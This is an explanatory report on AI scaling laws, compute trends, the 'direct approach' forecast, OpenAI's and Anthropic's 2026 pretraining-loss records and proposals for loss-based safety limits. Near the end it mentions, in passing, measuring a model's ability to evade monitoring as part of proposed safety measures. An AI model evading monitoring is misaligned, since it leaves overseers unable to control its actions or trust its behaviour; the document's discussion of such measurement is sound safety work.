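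Longer training runs have also contributed to the growth in compute, but they can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and will reach about nine months around 2027. A developer planning a longer run than that would do better to wait and start with newer methods. If runs stopped getting longer, compute growth would drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers added chips faster.

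It is also unclear whether the fivefold trend still holds, because closed developers have published little about their training runs since early 2025. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which is less than three times Epoch AI's rough estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024. Over those two years, the trend would give 25 times that estimate. A developer's total compute can therefore grow quickly without its individual training runs doing so, and forecasts based on the curve depend on growth in individual runs.

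### Loss will keep falling along the curve

The best evidence for this premise is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 10,000 times as much. Forecasts for runs of that size therefore assume that a curve will hold over another increase in compute as large as the one OpenAI tested.

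Text may run short before training runs reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, the best split for that much compute is a model with 41 trillion parameters and 820 trillion training tokens, well above Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens of usable public human text. By the 2023 formula for repeated data, three passes over all of that text would be worth about 860 trillion fresh tokens, which is just enough. But developers usually train smaller models on far more tokens per parameter, and they don't want to use all the text there is. They would need synthetic data, images and video to make up the difference, and existing loss curves don't measure how well those would substitute for human text.

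The other weakness is the loss floor, which is uncertain by more than a tenth of a nat. The first table shows that the floor can cut the expected yearly improvement to a quarter.

### Lower loss will bring the abilities in question

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's pass rates on coding problems well, but only 39% of tasks in a later review followed a simple trend with loss. Even a good forecast of benchmark scores may not predict the ability a forecaster cares about. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None of them, including the two that lead its index of benchmark results, met its standard for an employee.

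Barnett and a colleague at Epoch AI proposed a way to infer a model's ability from its loss without using benchmarks. This "direct approach" estimates how low the loss would have to be before an expert could no longer tell a model's writing from a person's.

### The direct approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, start from the gap between a model's loss and the floor. If the floor equals the true entropy of human text, the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between human text and the model's, which also measures how easily a judge can tell them apart. A perfect judge would know how probable each next token is in human text and in the model's. If a token has a probability of 0.02 in human text and 0.01 in the model's, seeing it doubles the odds that a human is writing, which is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of evidence. On human text, the average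 evidence per token equals the gap.

Suppose the judge starts with even odds and stops when 90% sure, which means odds of nine to one, or 2.2 nats of evidence either way. The judge is right nine times out of ten, so the average evidence at the end is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or 1.76 nats. The number of tokens the judge has to read is therefore about

1.76 / (L − E)

With the constants published in 2022, Chinchilla's gap is about 0.25 nats, and a perfect judge would need only about seven tokens.

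Because real judges miss most of the evidence, Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human expert needs a constant multiple, the slowdown, of the tokens a perfect judge needs. With a slowdown of 50, an expert would need about 360 tokens to identify Chinchilla. They call this token count the model's k-performance.

The next step is to choose how long a model has to go undetected. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a model is at least as competent as the people it imitates if an expert can't tell them apart. In their chess example, a grandmaster needs 250 moves to distinguish a model's play from another grandmaster's. Most games end sooner, so the model probably plays about as well as a grandmaster. For science, Epoch AI based its guess on the average length of a research paper, which it estimated at 5,600 tokens.

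Once a forecaster chooses a length and a slowdown, the formula gives the largest allowed gap, and the Chinchilla law gives the compute needed to reach it. This table uses a length of 10,000 tokens.

| Slowdown | Largest gap allowed (nats per token) | Compute, 2022 constants (FLOP) | Compute, 2024 constants (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0018 | 5 × 10^37 | 5 × 10^34 |
| 50 | 0.0088 | 10^33 | 6 × 10^30 |
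| 250 | 0.044 | 4 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^26 |

These figures are upper bounds for a model trained with the methods of 2022. A model can be competent without passing for human. Go programs, for example, play very well in a style that people easily recognize as a machine's. Automating research may also take less compute than learning to imitate every detail of how scientists write. An essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site treated 10^35 FLOP as the compute a model would need to write a scientific paper, and a reader objected that this turned an upper bound into a requirement.

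In *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, Barnett took 10^40 FLOP as a reasonable hard upper bound for transformative AI and 10^30 to 10^35 as his central range. In a discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, he estimated 10^32 FLOP with 2023 methods, give or take a factor of 1,000.

Epoch AI turned a bound on compute into dates by adding projections of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress. Because the method gives an upper bound, Epoch AI also lowered the compute estimates above 10^25 FLOP. It cut their distance from that point to five-sevenths on a logarithmic scale, so 10^32 became 10^30. The final version of the *Direct Approach interactive model* gives a 57% probability of transformative AI by 2030 and a median date of 2029. Epoch AI describes this as an extrapolation of trends, not its staff's overall view.

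The result depends heavily on guesses. Doubling the required length halves the permitted gap, which takes about 90 times the compute under the 2022 constants. Epoch AI's staff estimated the slowdown in an internal poll, with a median of 53 and a 15th-to-85th-percentile range of about 10 to 290. The first and last rows of the table span most of that range, and their compute differs by a factor of more than a billion under the 2022 constants. Convergence Analysis tried other plausible values for the length and the slowdown in *Now this is forecasting*, and the median date moved by decades. In 2023, before Epoch AI revised several inputs, the forecasting model's default median was 2036.

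*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* used forecasts from tournament participants for some of the inputs to the Direct Approach model. The model gave a 53% probability of transformative AI by 2070 with inputs from experienced forecasters, and 65% with inputs from subject experts. When asked for the probability directly, the same groups gave 3.75% and 16%, so they evidently doubted some part of the argument other than the inputs they had supplied.

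A more basic problem is that the method needs a very precise estimate of the floor. With a slowdown of 50, the permitted gap is less than 0.009 nats, but a 2024 refit of DeepMind's data moved the floor by 0.13 nats. If the true entropy of text were 0.01 nats below the fitted floor, a model could follow the curve forever and still be detectable within 10,000 tokens. A commenter on Barnett's post objected that the fitted floor describes one kind of model and training, not human language. Barnett agreed that the two could differ, for example because models have limited context, but thought they would match for a broad enough class of models.

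In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Sempere (2023) called the method elegant but questioned the slowdown. Judges who knew that they updated too slowly could correct for it, so he suspected that real judges sometimes misread evidence instead. He also noted that a model may write almost perfectly and still be identifiable by a rare but obvious mistake, as image generators were by the hands they drew. He described the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound, which limits its use for predicting when transformative AI will arrive.

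Other critics questioned whether imitating papers amounts to doing science. The constants come from general internet text, and loss on such text could fall without the model getting better at science. An important paper also goes beyond earlier ones, and research requires experiments as well as writing. Barnett accepted that science takes more than good reasoning and said he was mainly trying to predict when models could reason reliably over long texts.

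Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown. Volunteers would reveal a text word by word until they were 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it. This would replace one of the two main guesses with data, but it wouldn't locate the floor. The direct approach gives small gaps in loss a precise meaning, but the dates it predicts are too sensitive to unknown quantities to do much to support the forecasting argument.

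### Changes in method will not break the relation

The curves assume a fixed training method, but developers change their methods all the time. The usual way to include this in a forecast is the compute multiplier, the factor by which a better method or dataset cuts the compute needed to reach the same result. If a method has a multiplier of m, training with C operations gives the loss that the old method would have reached with m × C, called the effective compute:

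L = E + K × (m × C)^(−α)

A compute-efficiency multiplier of m shifts the curve left by log m on a logarithmic compute axis without changing its shape. A multiplier of 10 saves 90% of the compute needed to reach any given loss. If the curve has an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, the same multiplier lowers the loss at a fixed compute budget by 11%.

If a new method also changes the slope, its multiplier varies with compute. Suppose two methods reach the same loss with 1 petaflop/s-day, but one has an exponent of 0.050 and the other 0.055. The multiplier is 1 at 1 petaflop/s-day, 2 when the better method uses 1,000 petaflop/s-days, and 4 when it uses a million. A forecaster who measured the multiplier only on small models would miss most of the advantage at large scale.

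In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated how quickly methods improved between 2012 and 2023. They took the perplexities of 231 models on standard test texts and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and training token becomes more effective at a constant yearly rate. By their estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval of roughly 2 to 22 months.

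At the central estimate, methods improve 2.8-fold a year. If physical compute also grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows about 11-fold, and the loss in the worked example falls by 11% a year instead of 7%. But the interval is very wide. Over four years, a halving time of 22 months gives a multiplier of 4.5, eight months gives 64, and two months gives nearly 17 million.

A naive extrapolation by Ho and colleagues gives a multiplier of 22,000 from 2014 to 2023, compared with a millionfold increase in physical compute. They cautioned that they did not observe a gain that large in their data. Older designs such as LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small scales, so a multiplier measured on large models may not apply to small ones. Formulas with exponents that changed over time fitted about as well as the constant shift. The study is therefore good evidence that methods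 improved quickly, but it doesn't show that they only moved the curve sideways.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models to separate the effects of data from those of model design. They took one published training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the data from web pages popular on Reddit to a collection filtered by a trained classifier. Because the training texts differed, Patel and Han measured progress by scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss.

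At 10^19 FLOP, better data had a multiplier of 12.0 and better models one of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent. If they multiply, the combined factor is about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. That is slower than Ho and colleagues' central estimate but within their interval.

The result may not carry over to frontier models, since Grok 4 used about 50 million times as much compute as these experiments. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit more from careful filtering because they have little capacity to waste. They also suggest that many advances in model design mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible. Their experiments could not show such gains. The experiments also did not test synthetic data, which developers might use once further filtering stops helping.

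If most of the progress comes from data, a loss curve may also not show some of that progress, because the relation between loss and ability changes with the training data.

The largest recent multiplier is self-reported. Magic, which builds coding models, announced in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that its method was more than ten times as compute-efficient as those of the leading open-weight base models. It compared bits per byte on held-out text, fitted a scaling law to its own runs and calculated how much compute its method would need to match each competitor. The results for one competitor, DeepSeek V4 Pro, vary widely depending on which held-out text is used.

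| Held-out text | Magic's claimed multiplier over DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|
| Mathematics papers | 21 |
| Research papers overall | 45 |
| Private code | 48 |
| Computer science papers | 120 |
| Worked solutions to mathematics problems | 127 |

Magic aims to build the best model for coding and AI research, and it reports multipliers below 1 on some subjects it weighted less, so part of its advantage comes from choosing data that suits particular texts. The competitors may also be further past the compute-optimal point, which would widen the gap. Magic cites much smaller gains by other developers, 2.5 times for Kimi K3 and 3.3 times for Meta's Muse Spark, both relative to Kimi K2.

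The same results suggest that Magic's curve may be flattening. Over four runs, each with roughly ten times the compute of the one before, bits per byte on private code fell by 10%, then 9%, then 4%. One weak run could explain the last figure, but the slowdown also appears in the results on research papers. Magic adds that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve large ones, which is another reason to be cautious about multipliers measured at 10^19 FLOP.

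Differences in method already make compute a poor way to rank models from different developers. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller competitors. It scored 147 on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, and GPT-5 scored 150. Some observers suspect that Grok 4 lacked other developers' algorithmic improvements. The premise is more plausible for one developer's models than for the whole industry, but a forecaster still has to predict how quickly that developer's methods will improve.

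### What a logarithmic axis hides

The curves look encouraging partly because of how researchers draw them. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord objects to charts that plot ability on a linear vertical axis against compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, because a straight line on them makes steeply rising costs look like steady progress. He contrasts them with charts of Moore's law, whose logarithmic vertical axis makes exponential progress look merely steady.

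Ord's main examples are OpenAI's charts for its reasoning models o1 and o3, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The o1 charts plotted accuracy on a mathematics contest against the computation used in training and, separately, the computation used in answering. Running a model many times and keeping the best answer also produces nearly straight lines on such charts, at least between scores of about 20% and 80%, so the shape of a line alone can't show that a system is better than brute force. Ord guessed that o1 was better.

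o3's most expensive setting used more than 1,000 times as much compute per task as the cheapest version of o1. It cost around $3,000 to solve a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3. Ord estimated that the cost of a given result was falling about fourfold a year, a factor of three from better algorithms and 1.4 from cheaper computing. At that rate, the cost would fall a thousandfold in about five years.

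The reply is that compute has also grown exponentially. At fivefold growth a year, each tenfold increase in compute has taken about 17 months, so a straight line on the chart has also meant steady progress over time. But training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, so each tenfold increase has cost about six times as much as the one before. The growth in compute therefore explains the past pace of progress, but it is no reason to expect that pace to continue once spending stops growing exponentially.

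Ord would count a steeper slope or a higher plateau as better evidence of progress than a shift to the left, which only reduces the compute needed by a constant factor. But repeated shifts can offset growing compute requirements for as long as researchers keep finding new multipliers every year.

### Reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use

The pretraining curve plots loss against pretraining compute alone, but today's models also improve through reinforcement learning after pretraining and through generating more text before they answer, both of which use more compute. A model's score therefore depends on three amounts of compute, and a chart of any one of them describes progress only while the other two stay fixed.

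The curves also measure different things. Reinforcement learning can raise a model's scores on chosen tasks without lowering its loss on ordinary text, and the curve for mathematics problems may differ from the curve for other tasks.

Recent progress on benchmarks shows why forecasters need these extra curves. Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models first appeared, with o1-preview, in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Pretraining compute alone does not explain the difference. A separate Epoch AI analysis places the acceleration in April 2024, five months before o1-preview's release, so the timing only roughly supports the view that reasoning models caused it.

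Costs also differ, because a developer pays for training once but for computation with every answer. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000. At two operations per active parameter per token, each answer takes 2 × 10^16 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^14. A billion such answers would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as Epoch AI estimates for training GPT-4.

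Operation counts are also a less complete measure of hardware's capacity to generate text, because how fast chips do this depends heavily on memory and communication. Epoch AI estimates that in one year the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

A fair comparison of two reasoning models has to use the same amount of computation per question, or show both models' results over a range of amounts. OpenAI's published results for o1 and o3 did neither. Ord considers a chart from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, a better example. It shows how well people and several AI models did on machine-learning research tasks given different amounts of time. People's scores rose more steeply with time than the models' did.

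## Pretraining loss as a measure of progress between model generations

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses for models going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness intelligence that comes from the simple process of training a model to predict a very large body of text. If so, anyone tracking AI progress should track how well base models predict. Although the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, he published them because he considers shared safety measures urgent.

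### OpenAI's record

OpenAI measured every model on the same held-out code from its own codebase. The main figures appear in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and those for two models from 2024 and 2025 appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report. The last column converts each loss into the geometric mean probability that the model gave to the actual next token.

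| Model | Loss (nats per token) | Typical probability of the actual token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| Unnamed model | 0.76 | 47% |

Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. The typical probability reaches one half in that range, but this is a coincidence, since a different tokenizer or set of files would give different numbers. He also thinks a similar surge of advances in pretraining itself is conceivable as soon as 2027.

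The 0.76 figure was observed after the event. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary on the post, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the axis. The mathematics almost certainly depended on post-training as well, because a base model only continues text. So there is little reason to expect another developer's model to start proving theorems at an equivalent loss, and the forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is a guess based on one precedent.

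In the chart, GPT-5.2 has nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost three years earlier. GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a lower loss that OpenAI did not match again until GPT-5.5. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2's loss is far below GPT-5.2's.

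### A chart against date is not a scaling curve

OpenAI's chart plots loss against the date on which the company released or evaluated each model. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, as in a scaling curve, but OpenAI has not published the compute. Without it, readers cannot tell whether a fall in loss came from a larger run, a better method, better data or a mixture of these.

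An invented example shows how much the choice of axis matters. Two companies use identical methods, and both get a loss of 0.90 × C^(−0.05), where C is compute relative to their first model. One quadruples its compute every year. The other keeps its compute the same for three years, then catches up with the first in a single step.

| Year | Compute, steady company | Loss, steady company | Compute, pausing company | Loss, pausing company |
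|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.68 | 256 | 0.68 |

The pausing company's loss shows a sharp break in year 3 when plotted against date. The relation between compute and loss did not change, however, so every point from both companies lies on one straight line when loss is plotted against compute on logarithmic axes.

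Release dates add a smaller distortion. Companies release a model months after pretraining it, and that delay can vary. Suppose a company pretrains two models 12 months apart but releases the first after seven months and the second after three. The releases are then only eight months apart, and the loss appears to fall 50% faster than it did. A company can also build several products on one base model. Each new product then adds a later date with no fall in loss, which flattens the line of loss against release date even if the company is already pretraining its next base model.

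### The break in February 2026

METR, the evaluation organization, analysed the record two days after OpenAI published it. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines, joined at a break in February 2026, to the losses of the released models, leaving out an internal model that OpenAI had also plotted. The loss fell by 0.022 nats a year before the break and by 0.156 nats a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

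That ratio is imprecise. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work, gives a range of about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The range is wide because the earlier slope is close to zero, and dividing by a small number magnifies any error in it. If the loss had been falling by 0.035 a year before the break instead of 0.022, the ratio would be 4.5. The earlier slope also depends heavily on the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, where the loss fell by 0.08, about as much as the fitted line falls between 2022 and the break.

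Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would enter Pachocki's window of 0.70 to 0.68 in about five to six months if the faster slope continues, or in roughly three years if the slower one does.

One reading is that pretraining really has sped up. Better methods could explain the speedup, and so could AI systems that help find them. Don't Worry About the Vase favors this reading and says the figures should raise confidence that AI progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating.

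The rival interpretation is that OpenAI paused and then caught up, like the second company in the example. The unusual period would then be 2023 to 2025, when OpenAI put its effort into reasoning models, and the steep fall in loss should end once pretraining has caught up. The return to GPT-4.5's level fits this interpretation. GPT-5.2 had a loss of about 0.91 and GPT-4.5, an older and larger model, had a loss of 0.876, so somewhat more than a fifth of the fall from GPT-5.2 to 0.76 only returned OpenAI to a loss it had already reached. The rest of the fall was below the loss of any earlier OpenAI model.

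The dates alone don't show which of the two readings is right. Under the catch-up reading, steady progress would have led to these levels anyway. The average fall from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 0.76 in late 2026 is 0.05 to 0.06 nats a year, and GPT-5.2 was about 0.1 nats above a line drawn at that rate. But any record that starts slowly and ends quickly will "catch up" with a line drawn to its own last point. Choosing between the readings would be fairly easy if OpenAI published the compute of each run, because the 2026 models would lie on the same curve of loss against compute as the earlier ones if the catch-up reading is right, and below it if the other is.

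### Could the break come from the measurement?

Toby Ord, who had criticized the way AI companies plot results against compute, suspected that the shape of OpenAI's chart was an artifact of how the company measured loss. One of his objections concerns the text used for the measurement. Developers have trained recent models with more emphasis on code, so loss on code may have fallen faster than loss on language in general. Raschka, who is enthusiastic about the chart, lists the proportion of code in the training mix among the things pretraining teams still have to work out.

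In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tested Ord's objection on open-weight models, whose losses anyone can measure. He scored them on nine datasets, three each of web text, code and miscellaneous writing, all from after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three groups correlated strongly, and his results hardly depended on which group he used. This makes the objection less likely to explain a large break but doesn't rule it out, because one developer could still improve much faster on its own kind of code even if losses correlate strongly across many developers' models.

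The tokenizer may also explain part of the break. OpenAI moved from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens in GPT-4 to about 200,000 in GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer tokens, and so a higher loss per token for equally good predictions. If the new tokenizer needed 3% fewer tokens for this code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.877 with the old tokenizer, a real improvement over GPT-4 that the chart doesn't show. Correcting for this would make the earlier slope steeper by roughly 0.01 nats a year and reduce the ratio between the two slopes from seven to about five, so most of the break would remain.

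OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out dataset is small. This matters less for comparisons between models, because every model is tested on the same files and an unusually hard file raises all their losses. The greater risk is that a small set of files from one company resembles some models' training data more than others'.

### Why the benchmark indexes show no break

If base models suddenly improved much faster in 2026, test scores should also have risen faster. But METR found no break at the corresponding time in either of two indexes that combine many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and its own METR Capability Index.

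Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation in a note of 5 December, which Techkoll describes. They think test scores depend on both the quality of the base model, which the loss measures, and how effectively the model uses additional output tokens, for example to reason at length before answering. Both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly, so progress in using them can raise the scores even when the loss hardly changes. The balance between base-model quality and effective token use has shifted over time in OpenAI's models.

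Suppose, using invented numbers, that better use of tokens added 12 points to an index in 2025 and better base models added 2, while in 2026 they added 4 and 10. The index would rise by 14 points in both years, and this steady rise would hide a large change in the loss.

The explanation requires one source of progress to have slowed at about the time the other sped up. This is plausible, since a company that moves chips and researchers into pretraining has fewer left for reinforcement learning, but the researchers would have to show that the two changes coincided. They could test the same models with a small, fixed allowance of output tokens. If they are right, scores under that limit should have stayed fairly flat until early 2026 and then risen quickly. METR describes such notes as unfinished and less thoroughly reviewed than its reports, and this one doesn't necessarily represent METR's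 view.

An earlier result is compatible with it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress on three of four measures, including ECI, sped up when reasoning models arrived. The exception was WeirdML, a machine-learning test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions, though it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to reliably detect a change in trend.

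### Anthropic's record

Jared Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve. Anthropic also measures loss on its own code, so its losses aren't comparable with OpenAI's. According to oaoage, Kaplan says only the slopes are comparable.

Even the slopes depend on what is in each company's test files. Suppose half the tokens in one company's files are boilerplate that every model predicts almost perfectly. Those tokens add almost nothing to the total loss, so the company's average losses, and the declines between them, are about half what they would be without the boilerplate. A decline of 0.156 nats a year would appear as about 0.078. The ratio of a later slope to an earlier one stays the same because both halve, and the date of a bend doesn't change either, so these are the features one can reasonably compare across companies.

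METR updated its analysis after Kaplan's reply and found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was relatively flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. This gives some support to the catch-up explanation, since a company that never paused should have less catching up to do. But catching up alone would not explain Anthropic's apparent acceleration, so both companies may also have improved their methods or increased their compute faster.

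Test scores followed a different timetable. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running LessWrong thread, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separates the ECI record by company. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's made a similar change only in late 2025. Many people attribute the later acceleration to coding agents that speed up AI development. nostalgebraist suggests that the cause may simply be large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted a year or more after OpenAI, and points out that nobody credited coding agents for the 2024 acceleration because the agents of that time were too weak. OpenAI's test scores began rising faster well over a year before the loss turned downwards, which is hard to explain if both track the same thing.

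### Equal loss, unequal scores

Kaplan argues against relying on loss mainly by pointing to a set of models that predict code about equally well but differ greatly in what they can do. He takes their capability scores from an index that oaoage calls AECI. It appears to use the same scale as ECI, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

An index of this kind estimates a single ability for each model from its results on many tests of different difficulty. For a related index of mathematics, Epoch AI used the formula

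probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If a is 1, a model one unit more able has a 73% chance, and one two units more able has 88%. The fitting program finds the abilities and difficulties that best match all the results, and the researchers then stretch and shift the scale to put two chosen models at 130 and 150. Only differences between scores have a meaning: a model at 149 is not 17% more capable than one at 127.

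| Model | Loss (nats per token) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, both non-reasoning models, the loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. If loss alone determined the score at that rate, o3's 0.002 lower loss would raise its score over GPT-4o's by less than one point. It actually scores 22 points higher, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Nearly all of that gain must come from something the loss doesn't measure, and the obvious candidate is large-scale reinforcement learning and the long reasoning it teaches. The nearly identical losses also suggest that OpenAI built o1 and o3 on a base model very close to GPT-4o's.

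GPT-4.5 predicted code better than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so ranking the two models by loss would have put them in the wrong order.

Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its revised version (widely known as 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. Loss still seems informative for comparing models with similar post-training, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. It fails when post-training changes a lot from one model to the next, as it did across the industry in 2024 and 2025.

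Pachocki acknowledges in his post that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, does not reduce the model's perplexity.

### Loss as a limit

Pachocki proposes that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. As Kaplan describes it, each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, linked the idea to an earlier White House accord in which AI companies agreed to establish safety standards. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural quantity to track and limit.

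If companies measure loss on private test files, a common limit can't be a single number, because a limit of 0.70 on OpenAI's code has no definite equivalent at Anthropic. The companies would need either a shared text that none of them trains on, or a rule about how far each may improve on one of its own earlier models. Don't Worry About the Vase says that how loss changes across one company's models matters most at first, and that figures that can't yet be compared across companies would be acceptable.

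Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The most important, which his examples demonstrate, is that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds.

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on pretraining loss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and fitted their ECI scores as a linear function of the base model's loss and the release date. The date coefficient, which is the yearly gain at a fixed loss, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year. If these results apply to the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, since 6.9 is 52%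 of 13.3.

Ivanov doubts that they necessarily do, especially once a limit is in force. Developers who could no longer improve their base models would put more into post-training, so the gain at fixed loss might be larger than when they could do both. The step from GPT-4o to o3 took about 11 months and brought 22 points at almost constant loss, more than three times Ivanov's rate. He adds that halving the rate of progress might still be worthwhile, or even the right amount of slowing.

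The next drawback Kaplan lists is that developers can manipulate the loss. Cheating on most benchmarks means making a model look better than it is, but a company facing a loss limit would want its model to look worse, which is easy to do. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to some tokens that occur in the text, so its loss is infinite, but it could be as capable as any other model.

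A less absurd trick would be to multiply all the model's probabilities by 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 evenly over the vocabulary. This raises the loss by about −ln 0.9, or 0.1 nats, so a model at 0.76 moves to about 0.86, which undoes most of its improvement over GPT-4. The model still ranks the possible tokens in the same order, and the company can reverse the change at any time. An inspector with access to the model would notice such a crude change. Choices about the test format or the mix of training text would be harder to object to, because developers routinely make such choices for legitimate reasons. For instance, a company could hold back most of its code for a later stage of training and report the loss from before that stage.

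Finally, Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be a riskier way to make models more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems. He also reports Anthropic's concern that companies would use the waiting time to find better training methods. A limit on loss would stop companies from training better models but not from doing this research, so compute multipliers would accumulate. When the limit was lifted, the next model could be a much larger step than any the limit had prevented.

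### Limits on compute, on loss and on tested ability

The alternatives are the compute thresholds already written into law and limits based on what models do in tests.

| Limit on | When the developer knows the figure | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before the run | Size of the run | Better methods and data |
| Pretraining loss | During pretraining, with a good forecast beforehand | Size, methods and data together | Reinforcement learning, reasoning at the time of use |
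| Tested ability | After training | All of these, as far as they affect the tests | Abilities outside the tests, or that testers fail to bring out |

These limits would have stopped different OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. A loss limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5, at 0.876, but not o3, at 0.902. A limit of 140 on the capability score would have stopped o1 and o3 but not GPT-4.5. A compute limit might well have stopped GPT-4.5 first too, since it was the larger model, unless the limit also counted enough reinforcement learning compute to stop o3.

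A developer can calculate training compute in advance, but better methods can produce a capable model using less compute than a fixed threshold, as Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models suggests. Loss reflects both better methods and larger runs, since either can lower it. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thought perplexity was much better than compute alone, but doubted that it was exactly the right measure for pacing.

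Tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about, and they would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5. But by the time a company has the results, the model exists, and its staff may already be using it. Scaling laws can forecast loss well before a run ends, while forecasts of task scores are much less dependable. Lorica points out that loss has remained useful as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, which is a strong argument for Pachocki's side. Loss can keep falling after a model would have reached 100% on a test, although it does approach a floor.

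OpenAI and Anthropic differ mainly in how much weight they would give loss. Pachocki proposed using it together with other measurements, and Kaplan published Anthropic's curve and wants to work on shared measures. In November, Don't Worry About the Vase had criticized Anthropic for preferring tests of ability without naming a concrete one. Kaplan's reply partly addresses this criticism. He wants to combine measures of overall capability, of a model's ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others.

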